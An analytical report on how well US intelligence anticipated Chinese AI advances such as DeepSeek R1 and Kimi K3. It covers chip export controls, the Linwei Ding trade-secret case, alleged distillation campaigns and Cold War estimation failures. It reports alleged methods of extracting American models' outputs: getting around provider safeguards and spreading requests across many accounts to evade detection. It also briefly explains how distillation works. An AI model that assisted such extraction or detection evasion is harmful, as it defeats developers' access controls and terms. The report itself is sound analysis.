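The main training run took under two months on 2,048 H800 chips. DeepSeek stated that its published training cost left out earlier research and trial runs, and the figure also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. Buying the chips would have cost about $61 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. According to a House committee, High-Flyer had put about $420 million into DeepSeek. That is 75 times the published training cost.

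The number is credible as a rental bill for one training run. The usual compute formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the main run. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would average about 340 trillion operations per second, or 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed, which is a plausible level of efficiency.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's count. It puts the cost at $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. OpenAI later trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, in 2.1 million H100-hours, according to figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, so DeepSeek was not the only developer able to complete a single training run for a few million dollars.

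V3 was cheap to train partly because it is divided into expert networks and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic to about an eighteenth. DeepSeek also did much of the work with 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. Because Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips to comply with export rules, DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips could exchange results while they calculated. They had already tested the expert networks and a memory-saving technique in V2, eight months earlier.

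The exaggeration came from comparisons with American models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models, which implies that each rival cost about $280 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He competes with DeepSeek, but if he was right, V3 cost perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much. That was still a real achievement, and V2's low prices had been an early sign of it, but it did not show that a laboratory could reach the frontier for $6 million.

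### DeepSeek's chips and the export controls

SemiAnalysis published the main alternative to DeepSeek's account, an estimate of all the chips the company could use. It does not conflict with the figure of 2,048 chips, which counts only those that trained V3. The table converts the estimate into H100e using the chips' published 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Estimated number | H100e | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China before R1? | Best public evidence |
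|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until 2022 | DeepSeek's own paper |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until 2023 | DeepSeek reported using 2,048 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No | Claims by officials, which Nvidia disputes |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | | |

Some commentators described the 50,000 newer chips (all except the A100s) as "50,000 H100s", but their combined peak speed was about half what that many H100s would provide. SemiAnalysis has contacts in the chip trade but did not publish enough of its working for outsiders to check the split. The 2026 leak suggests that even 27,700 may be too high.

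The table also weakens the idea that DeepSeek succeeded despite the controls. An and colleagues date the A100 cluster to 2021, before Washington restricted that chip. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as an H100, and Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 entirely on legally bought chips. R1 showed that the 2022 rules had left a large gap, but it came too early to show whether the tighter 2023 rules were working, because laboratories can use chips for years after buying them.

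Analysts should have expected DeepSeek's January 2025 releases. Nvidia had publicly announced the H800 chip, and Washington had banned its export to China because it was too powerful. It was still uncertain whether DeepSeek also had H100s, which analysts cannot determine from a model's test scores.

### The House report and later disclosures

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China and censored answers to suit the Communist Party. It also found that the company had very likely copied American models through unlawful distillation and appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted chips.

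The committee relied on SemiAnalysis for its count of DeepSeek's chips. The count covered chips that were "currently restricted", including A100s and H800s that DeepSeek could have bought before the rules changed, so it does not establish that DeepSeek obtained tens of thousands of chips illegally. The committee also cited unproven charges against three people in Singapore, which it linked to chips for DeepSeek.

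For distillation, it had testimony from OpenAI, which said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI has access to its account records, so it is a better source on this than any outside analyst. But it is also a competitor of DeepSeek, and the public has not seen the records.

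DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. Turning V3's base model into R1 had taken 147,000 H800 hours on 512 chips, which would cost $294,000 at the same rental price. DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s in preparatory work. It said V3's training data contained web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not included these answers deliberately.

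The later record supports some parts of this account better than others:

- The training cost stands as a rental estimate. With R1's extra training it comes to about $5.9 million, still without the research behind it.
- DeepSeek has itself confirmed the 10,000 A100s and the use of H800s. Nobody has published proof of the 10,000 H100s.
- DeepSeek has admitted indirect learning from OpenAI's output, while the deliberate copying that OpenAI described remains an accusation.

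In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times. This makes OpenAI's complaint more plausible, but an accusation against several developers, made 20 months after R1, does not establish how DeepSeek built that model. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeated its DeepSeek findings in 2026, but this added no independent confirmation.

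### Collection, analysis and attention

A government can miss a foreign advance because its agencies never obtained the evidence, because they misread it, or because they read it correctly but policymakers ignored their assessment. Each failure needs a different remedy. More spies would help only with the first, and would help little when the evidence is in a published paper.

The public record does not show which failure occurred in DeepSeek's case, or whether the agencies failed at all. They have released no assessment of DeepSeek from 2024 and have not said whether they wrote one. Officials have mostly described their reactions. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt called DeepSeek a "wake-up call to the American AI industry" and said that the National Security Council was reviewing it, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek breakthrough and what it means for national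 security*. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* on 28 January that the administration appeared to share investors' surprise. Officials may have ordered the review because they had no warning, or to update an earlier one.

A lack of available evidence is the least likely explanation. The papers were in English, the models were free, and anybody could try the preview of R1. An agency might still have failed to collect this material, since open-source collection has often had low priority. The Pentagon employees' use of the chatbot is poor evidence either way. The Cipher Brief takes it as a sign that some national security staff knew of the chatbot's abilities, but they may have just wanted a chatbot, and nothing indicates that they told an analyst about it.

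The Cipher Brief's article infers a failure to warn because senior officials in both administrations said they were surprised. That inference is shaky, since officials who ignored a warning or never saw it would also be surprised. A warning was more likely than usual to be ignored or missed because one written in November or December would have gone to people about to leave office, and R1 was released on the day their successors arrived.

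Misjudgment by analysts still seems the best explanation. The private experts the agencies might have consulted had the same evidence and made the same mistake. OpenAI estimated its lead fairly accurately but expected an American company to close it. Investors had the cost figure for a month before they reacted. People who assumed the laboratory with the most chips would always be ahead had little reason to look for a challenger with relatively few. An analyst who considered the cluster, V2's prices and the November preview together could have written in early December that a small Chinese firm might match OpenAI's reasoning model within months. The main uncertainty would have been whether the full model would perform as well as its preview suggested.

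The House committee saw the problem as a lack of coordinated monitoring. It called the government's approach to strategic surprise "piecemeal" and recommended tracking the companies, researchers, data centers, energy projects and smuggling networks that matter most to Chinese progress. Such a list would help with collection, but it could also keep analysts focused on firms that are already well known, so someone would need to keep looking beyond it for the next DeepSeek.

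### Kimi K3 as a second test

Eighteen months later, on 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and American technology shares fell again. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that K3 had surprised the industry, and quoted an analyst who called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025. About a week before the release, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

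K3 did not clearly refute that forecast. Moonshot itself said the model was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, put the model at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. An unofficial calculation of its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index placed it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If that score was right, anyone who had extended the trend line would have predicted K3's overall ability, though perhaps not the month of its release.

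The public had far better measurements this time. K3 scored 1,679 on a website coding ranking based on users' preferences, ahead of Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, it solved only about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported both results together, so readers could see that the model was excellent at website coding but well behind in advanced mathematics. UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber tests seven days after K3's release, whereas CAISI's first public evaluation of DeepSeek came more than eight months after R1.

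Cost also caused less confusion. K3 averaged $0.94 per task on one set of tests, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. These are prices for using the models, not training costs, but they made it hard to claim that a Chinese model had matched its rivals at a fiftieth of the cost. Moonshot was also a known competitor whose previous models CAISI had tested.

How Moonshot built K3 remained in dispute. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the company of distilling Fable and of using servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* reported that the Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded". On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones,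 according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He gave no technical details.

ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) relayed doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale, because Anthropic had released it only 15 days before K3. But Chiacu and her colleagues reported that the US government had forced Fable's withdrawal about a month before K3 appeared, so Moonshot may have had access before 1 July. A few weeks would be enough to collect Fable's answers for the last stage of training, but not to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that distillation alone could not explain the results.

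Kratsios's claims are the best sign that collection had improved. Within six days of the release, he named a chip, a country and an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models. In *White House*, Stan (2026) reported that officials had already been examining whether companies were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Claims that specific are hard to assemble in less than a week, so the government was probably watching Moonshot before July. Officials have not said whether anyone also told them how good the next model would be.

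## How China collects on American AI

Distillation, which Kratsios accused Moonshot of, is a recent way for Chinese organizations to learn from American AI. They have studied foreign science for much longer through a state system that works mainly from published sources. Employees have also stolen from American companies, though few such cases in AI are public. Most of the evidence for these activities comes from American researchers, prosecutors and companies, because Beijing does not disclose its covert collection.

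### A state system for reading foreign science

Hannas and Chang (2019), analysts at CSET, trace the effort to shortly after 1949, when China's new government wanted to "leap past" basic research and catch up with advanced nations. In a later study for CSET, they say that the rules for monitoring foreign science through open sources date from 1958 and that the system helped China develop nuclear weapons. They estimate its staff at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. The system has more than a dozen professional journals and specialists in all the relevant sciences.

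The best-known civilian institution is the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry. It gathers and indexes foreign journals, conference papers and technical reports. Other ministries, provinces and the armed forces have their own institutes. The institutes supply databases and surveys of foreign work to officials deciding what to fund. They also work directly with laboratories, since a researcher seeking state money often needs an institute to search the literature and certify that the idea is new.

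The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "intelligence" and "information". Hannas and Chang think this may help explain why Chinese officials turn to open sources first, while American agencies mostly use them to support secret reporting. They recommended that the US government create a national center to analyze foreign science.

The estimate of 100,000 staff is several years old, and software can now do much of the translating and summarizing that people once did. AI laboratories need the system less than most users do, because their engineers can read an American paper the day it appears. The system is probably more useful to officials, and to factories and provincial institutes that cannot follow the field themselves.

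### Where monitoring becomes acquisition

China's system monitors what rivals can do and also acquires the means to do the same. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) reports that science diplomats at Chinese embassies and consulates in 52 countries follow local breakthroughs and look for investment opportunities for Chinese firms. A single diplomat's report on a promising start-up could therefore both inform an assessment in Beijing and lead to a purchase.

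With most technologies, assessing a rival's progress is fairly distinct from copying its work, because someone who has read about a jet engine still cannot build one. The two are much closer in AI. A paper that explains a training method shows how advanced its authors are and also lets a competent reader copy the method. A model's answers can likewise be used to test that model or to train another.

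### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-documented theft from an American AI company was by Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The secrets in them concerned the infrastructure for training models rather than the models themselves: Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

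Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a larger total of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors had access to much of the material, and that nobody had shown he sold any of it.

Ding told potential investors in his Chinese company that he could copy and improve on Google's computing platform. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting the company.

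Google found Ding's first uploads 19 months after he made them, according to the March 2024 indictment. The company noticed a new upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads.

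In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence was too weak to prove that, during the months of the uploads, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a state talent program, one of the clearest links to the government, only in late 2023. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

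On 1 September a judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The FBI had called the January verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, so for now there appears to be no such conviction. The case is still good evidence that an employee could take valuable files from a leading AI company for months without being caught. Prosecutors did not prove that Ding was working for Chinese intelligence, so the case is poor evidence of how it operates.

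### The July hearing and the laboratories' security

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was doing too little to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, blamed the shift of resources after 2001 from tracking Chinese spies to counterterrorism. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said that counterintelligence now has to cover a broader range of targets, especially private companies.

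Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House has ordered agencies to help safeguard AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research. The witnesses based their argument more on China's motives and America's weak defenses than on new cases of theft.

Few security failures at AI companies become public, and not all of them involve a foreign state. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. In September 2026 Google's threat researchers wrote that hackers with various motives were increasingly targeting "proprietary AI models and source code", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms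 are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

Nobody has publicly shown that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a thief would copy the weights, leaving the originals in place, and would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### What a model's answers give away

Distillation requires no break-in. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model on them. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

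- Loss = −Σ log P(next token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the answer so far)

P is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise P, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. In the original form of distillation, training also uses the probability that the teacher assigned to every alternative token. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its text, so someone copying the model needs more examples.

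Answers that include reasoning steps are more useful than results alone because the student can learn the method. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades in reinforcement learning. Ordinary answers do not reveal the teacher's weights or how its makers organized the training.

Even a few thousand answers from an American model can be useful for training a Chinese one. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, separately reviewed more than 60 papers in which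 scientists linked to China's military tried to transfer the reasoning of Western models into smaller ones, according to Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs*. These researchers published what they did, whereas the companies that American officials accuse of distillation allegedly disguised it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic complained that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or almost 700 per account. If each exchange contained, for illustration, 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. That would be a negligible 0.1% of the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's main training run for V4-Pro, and Anthropic attributed the exchanges to three companies. But the Shanghai team used only about one example for every 1,500 of these exchanges, so this much material could matter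 a lot in post-training.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. For Z.ai, the table also draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

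| Company | Alleged period | Models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1 and V3, including reasoning and writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude (including Fable 5), Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3, including software and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen, including software and customer service |
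| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2, including reasoning and software |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Step 4, for coding and independent tasks |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across many accounts and resellers to avoid detection. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The speed suggests an organized operation and close monitoring of American releases.

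Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the stated period ended. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but models that came out after R1 cannot explain the original releases that surprised Washington. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

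The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the "true cost" of distilled data. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost only $100,000. The objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what American laboratories spent to develop the models that produced the data.

The agencies claim only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and they published no direct evidence that the state ordered them. In the documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation in manufacturing but does not tell companies to distill American models. The public evidence therefore suggests that companies are copying their competitors, and that the government may know and has reason to approve.

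### The House report and China's replies

In November 2026 two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models", as the House Homeland Security Committee worded it. They also found that American firms help supply training data to Chinese developers. Some of those firms are data-labeling companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

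The report adds little public evidence on how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. The committees drew on the September advisory and took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These companies know how well Chinese models work but not how Chinese laboratories trained them. The committees also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings, and the report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

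China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies have disclosed in their reports that they distill Chinese models.

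The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Anysphere built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. But Moonshot had released that model for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing models on their models' answers and do not authorize access from China. The dispute is therefore about whether the use was permitted and whether it was disguised. American laboratories are also vulnerable on permission, since artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work.

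Chinese officials were less combative in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection.

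None of the six accused companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment for its article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A year before the advisory, DeepSeek said in *Nature* that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's answers in V3's training data.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers and comparing the results. The Chinese laboratories could do this, but nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

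An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Neither side offered figures. DeepSeek's published work partly supports the second view, because distillation cannot explain its cheap cluster or its efficient use of slower chips.

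Distillation probably gave Chinese laboratories a real advantage in post-training, especially in reasoning and coding. The evidence does not show whether it shortened their lag behind American models by one month or six. If American companies blocked most distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind, the case for a large effect would be stronger. But Washington tightened its chip rules in November, so analysts would have trouble telling whether the wider gap came from those rules or from the loss of distillation.

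### What Beijing can learn without spying

Chinese analysts can read the same permits and company filings that private researchers use to measure American data centers and chip sales, so they can estimate American computing power much more easily than American analysts can estimate China's. They can also follow public debates in Congress about the government's weaknesses.

American laboratories reveal much less about how they train their best models than DeepSeek did about V4-Pro, so American analysts may learn more about training from Chinese papers than Chinese analysts do from American ones. That could change, since the Hoover Institution listed "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the features of China's science system in 2025.

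Anyone with an account can also test an American model once it is on sale. In the September advisory, the agencies advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling those users. This could make such tests less reliable, since a Chinese analyst who received altered answers might underestimate the model. But the agencies published the advice, so Chinese testers know to compare answers from several accounts.

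China therefore has little need for spies to track American investment or the quality of released models. Spies would be more useful for learning about unreleased models and unpublished training methods, and for stealing weights.

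## The Cold War record on Soviet weapons programs

Outsiders can check the accuracy of many Cold War intelligence estimates, because the United States has declassified them and historians know much of what the Soviet Union built. The same check isn't possible for DeepSeek, because American agencies have not released what they wrote about it before January 2025. Four Cold War cases are useful for thinking about AI: the first Soviet atomic bomb, the "missile gap", a secret biological weapons program and Soviet computing. Soviet computing is the closest in subject, since the CIA was assessing Soviet AI research as early as 1964.

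### The atomic bomb

After 1945 the US government wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates first estimated that this would happen between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the estimate became more precise but less accurate as analysts worked on it. By July 1948 they called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

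Soviet security left analysts with little direct evidence, so they based their estimates on the country's uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that it had little usable ore. The United States and Britain had taken control of the best foreign sources, and Western governments were restricting exports of related equipment. The analysts then used the pace of the American bomb project to estimate how long a Soviet bomb would take.

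Intelligence officers also had better evidence, which they discounted. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which is used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. A source later supplied papers for three rail cars of the calcium, bound for a uranium plant near Moscow. The officers already knew that a team of German uranium specialists worked there, partly from the team's letters home.

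That much calcium could have supported up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviets would have used up their estimated uranium supply in under four years. Either the calcium figures or the geological estimate of that supply had to be wrong, and the analysts trusted the geological estimate. But the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

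The American timetable was also a poor guide because the Soviets could learn from the American project. They knew that a bomb would work, they could read what Washington had published about the project, and they had spies inside it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test, writes that espionage saved them a year or two. Yet Steury found that as late as 1950 the CIA office believed the Soviets had gained nothing from espionage. The office produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to atomic energy.

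The United States was much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. The Air Force had a separate detection system, which had run routinely only since the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris in its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. Scientists at the contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analyzed the samples, while the Navy found more debris in rainwater and British planes found it north of Scotland. Within about two weeks the Air Force concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August.

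President Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Burr notes that three days earlier a CIA office had issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's forecast of the first Soviet atomic test was off by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the CIA had thought possible. The test came almost four years before the date it had thought most probable. An agency that gives both an earliest possible and a most probable date for a foreign AI system could defend itself the same way, so its readers should decide beforehand which date they will judge it by.

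### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians began to fear a missile gap, in which Soviet ICBMs would greatly outnumber American ones. U.S. intelligence agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would have and when. The table combines figures from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) and three declassified documents: the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), and the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

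| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers in 1961 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible by mid-1961 | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 (Air Force: 185) | 350–450 (Air Force: 640) |
| August 1960 | | CIA director: 400 (Air Force: 700; Army and Navy: 200) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Air Force: at least 120; Army and Navy: "a few") | 150–300 (Air Force: 550; Army and Navy: 100–200) |
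| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) |
| Actual number | 4 in mid-1961 | 91 |

The agencies knew a good deal about the missile. They monitored test flights, and U-2 spy planes had photographed the test range at Tyuratam. But they knew almost nothing about its deployment. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only Tyuratam.

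According to the CIA's review, the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there were no missiles. This was a reasonable starting point, because U-2s had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union. But Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, had calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left traces. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief correctly argued that the absence of such traces was evidence against a large force, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

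Lacking evidence, analysts relied on assumptions. The first Soviet ICBM kept doing well in tests, so they expected the Soviets to deploy it widely. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the USSR was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA papers treated the claim as fact. The agencies later concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a smaller one.

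Institutional interests made the error worse. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services. They were writing for the CIA, whose rival in this dispute was the Air Force, but the numbers support their claim. The main estimate for mid-1961, which the CIA defended before the Senate, was still at least 35 times too high. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and were more accurate about ICBMs, though they did poorly on medium-range missiles. British and American estimates differed largely because the analysts made different assumptions.

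U-2 photographs were sharp but covered too little ground to settle the matter. The flights over the Soviet Union ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a plane whose targets included suspected missile complexes. In August a Corona satellite returned the program's first usable film. Its pictures had far less detail than the U-2's but covered much more territory. A December mission photographed an ICBM site. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. Many suspected locations were empty, while two confirmed or possible complexes appeared where nobody had suspected any.

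Other sources helped explain the pictures. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told the CIA and the British in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. Reports of a disastrous explosion at Tyuratam in October 1960, followed by new test flights, showed that a second type of missile was in development. Together, this evidence suggested why there had been so few of the first. The agencies now forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91.

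### The swing back and Team B

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that analysts in the 1960s instead tended to underestimate future Soviet forces because they did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed America's missiles. By the mid-1970s, critics were accusing the agency of complacency.

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H.W. Bush, let outside experts, known as Team B, write competing estimates from the same secret evidence. Separate panels studied Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the panel on strategic aims, which concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war, much as the Air Force had argued in 1960. The panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do.

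The complaint about mirror-imaging was fair, and the atomic bomb estimates are a good example of the problem. But the panel repeated the main mistake of the missile gap. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested they might have anyway. It also expected them to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they had by then.

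The exercise was a weak test of the CIA's work because the organizers chose Pipes's panel for its harsher view of Soviet aims. An outside review of estimates of Chinese AI would be more useful with two panels, one arguing that the agencies underestimate the laboratories' progress and the other that they overestimate it.

### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then enlarged its weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization and did some medical work. Including the military laboratories, the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

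Western agencies had one large clue, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Some American scientists, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, found the Soviet explanation plausible. But a team he led to the city after the Soviet collapse published evidence in 1994 that the victims had been downwind of the military site. Although the American government publicly accused Moscow during the 1980s of violating the ban on biological weapons, Western agencies knew little about the civilian institutes and badly underestimated the size of the program.

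Most of the other information about the Soviet biological weapons program came from human sources. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad for the Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to France, and described the network and its work on plague. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied doing any weapons work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had continued after the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

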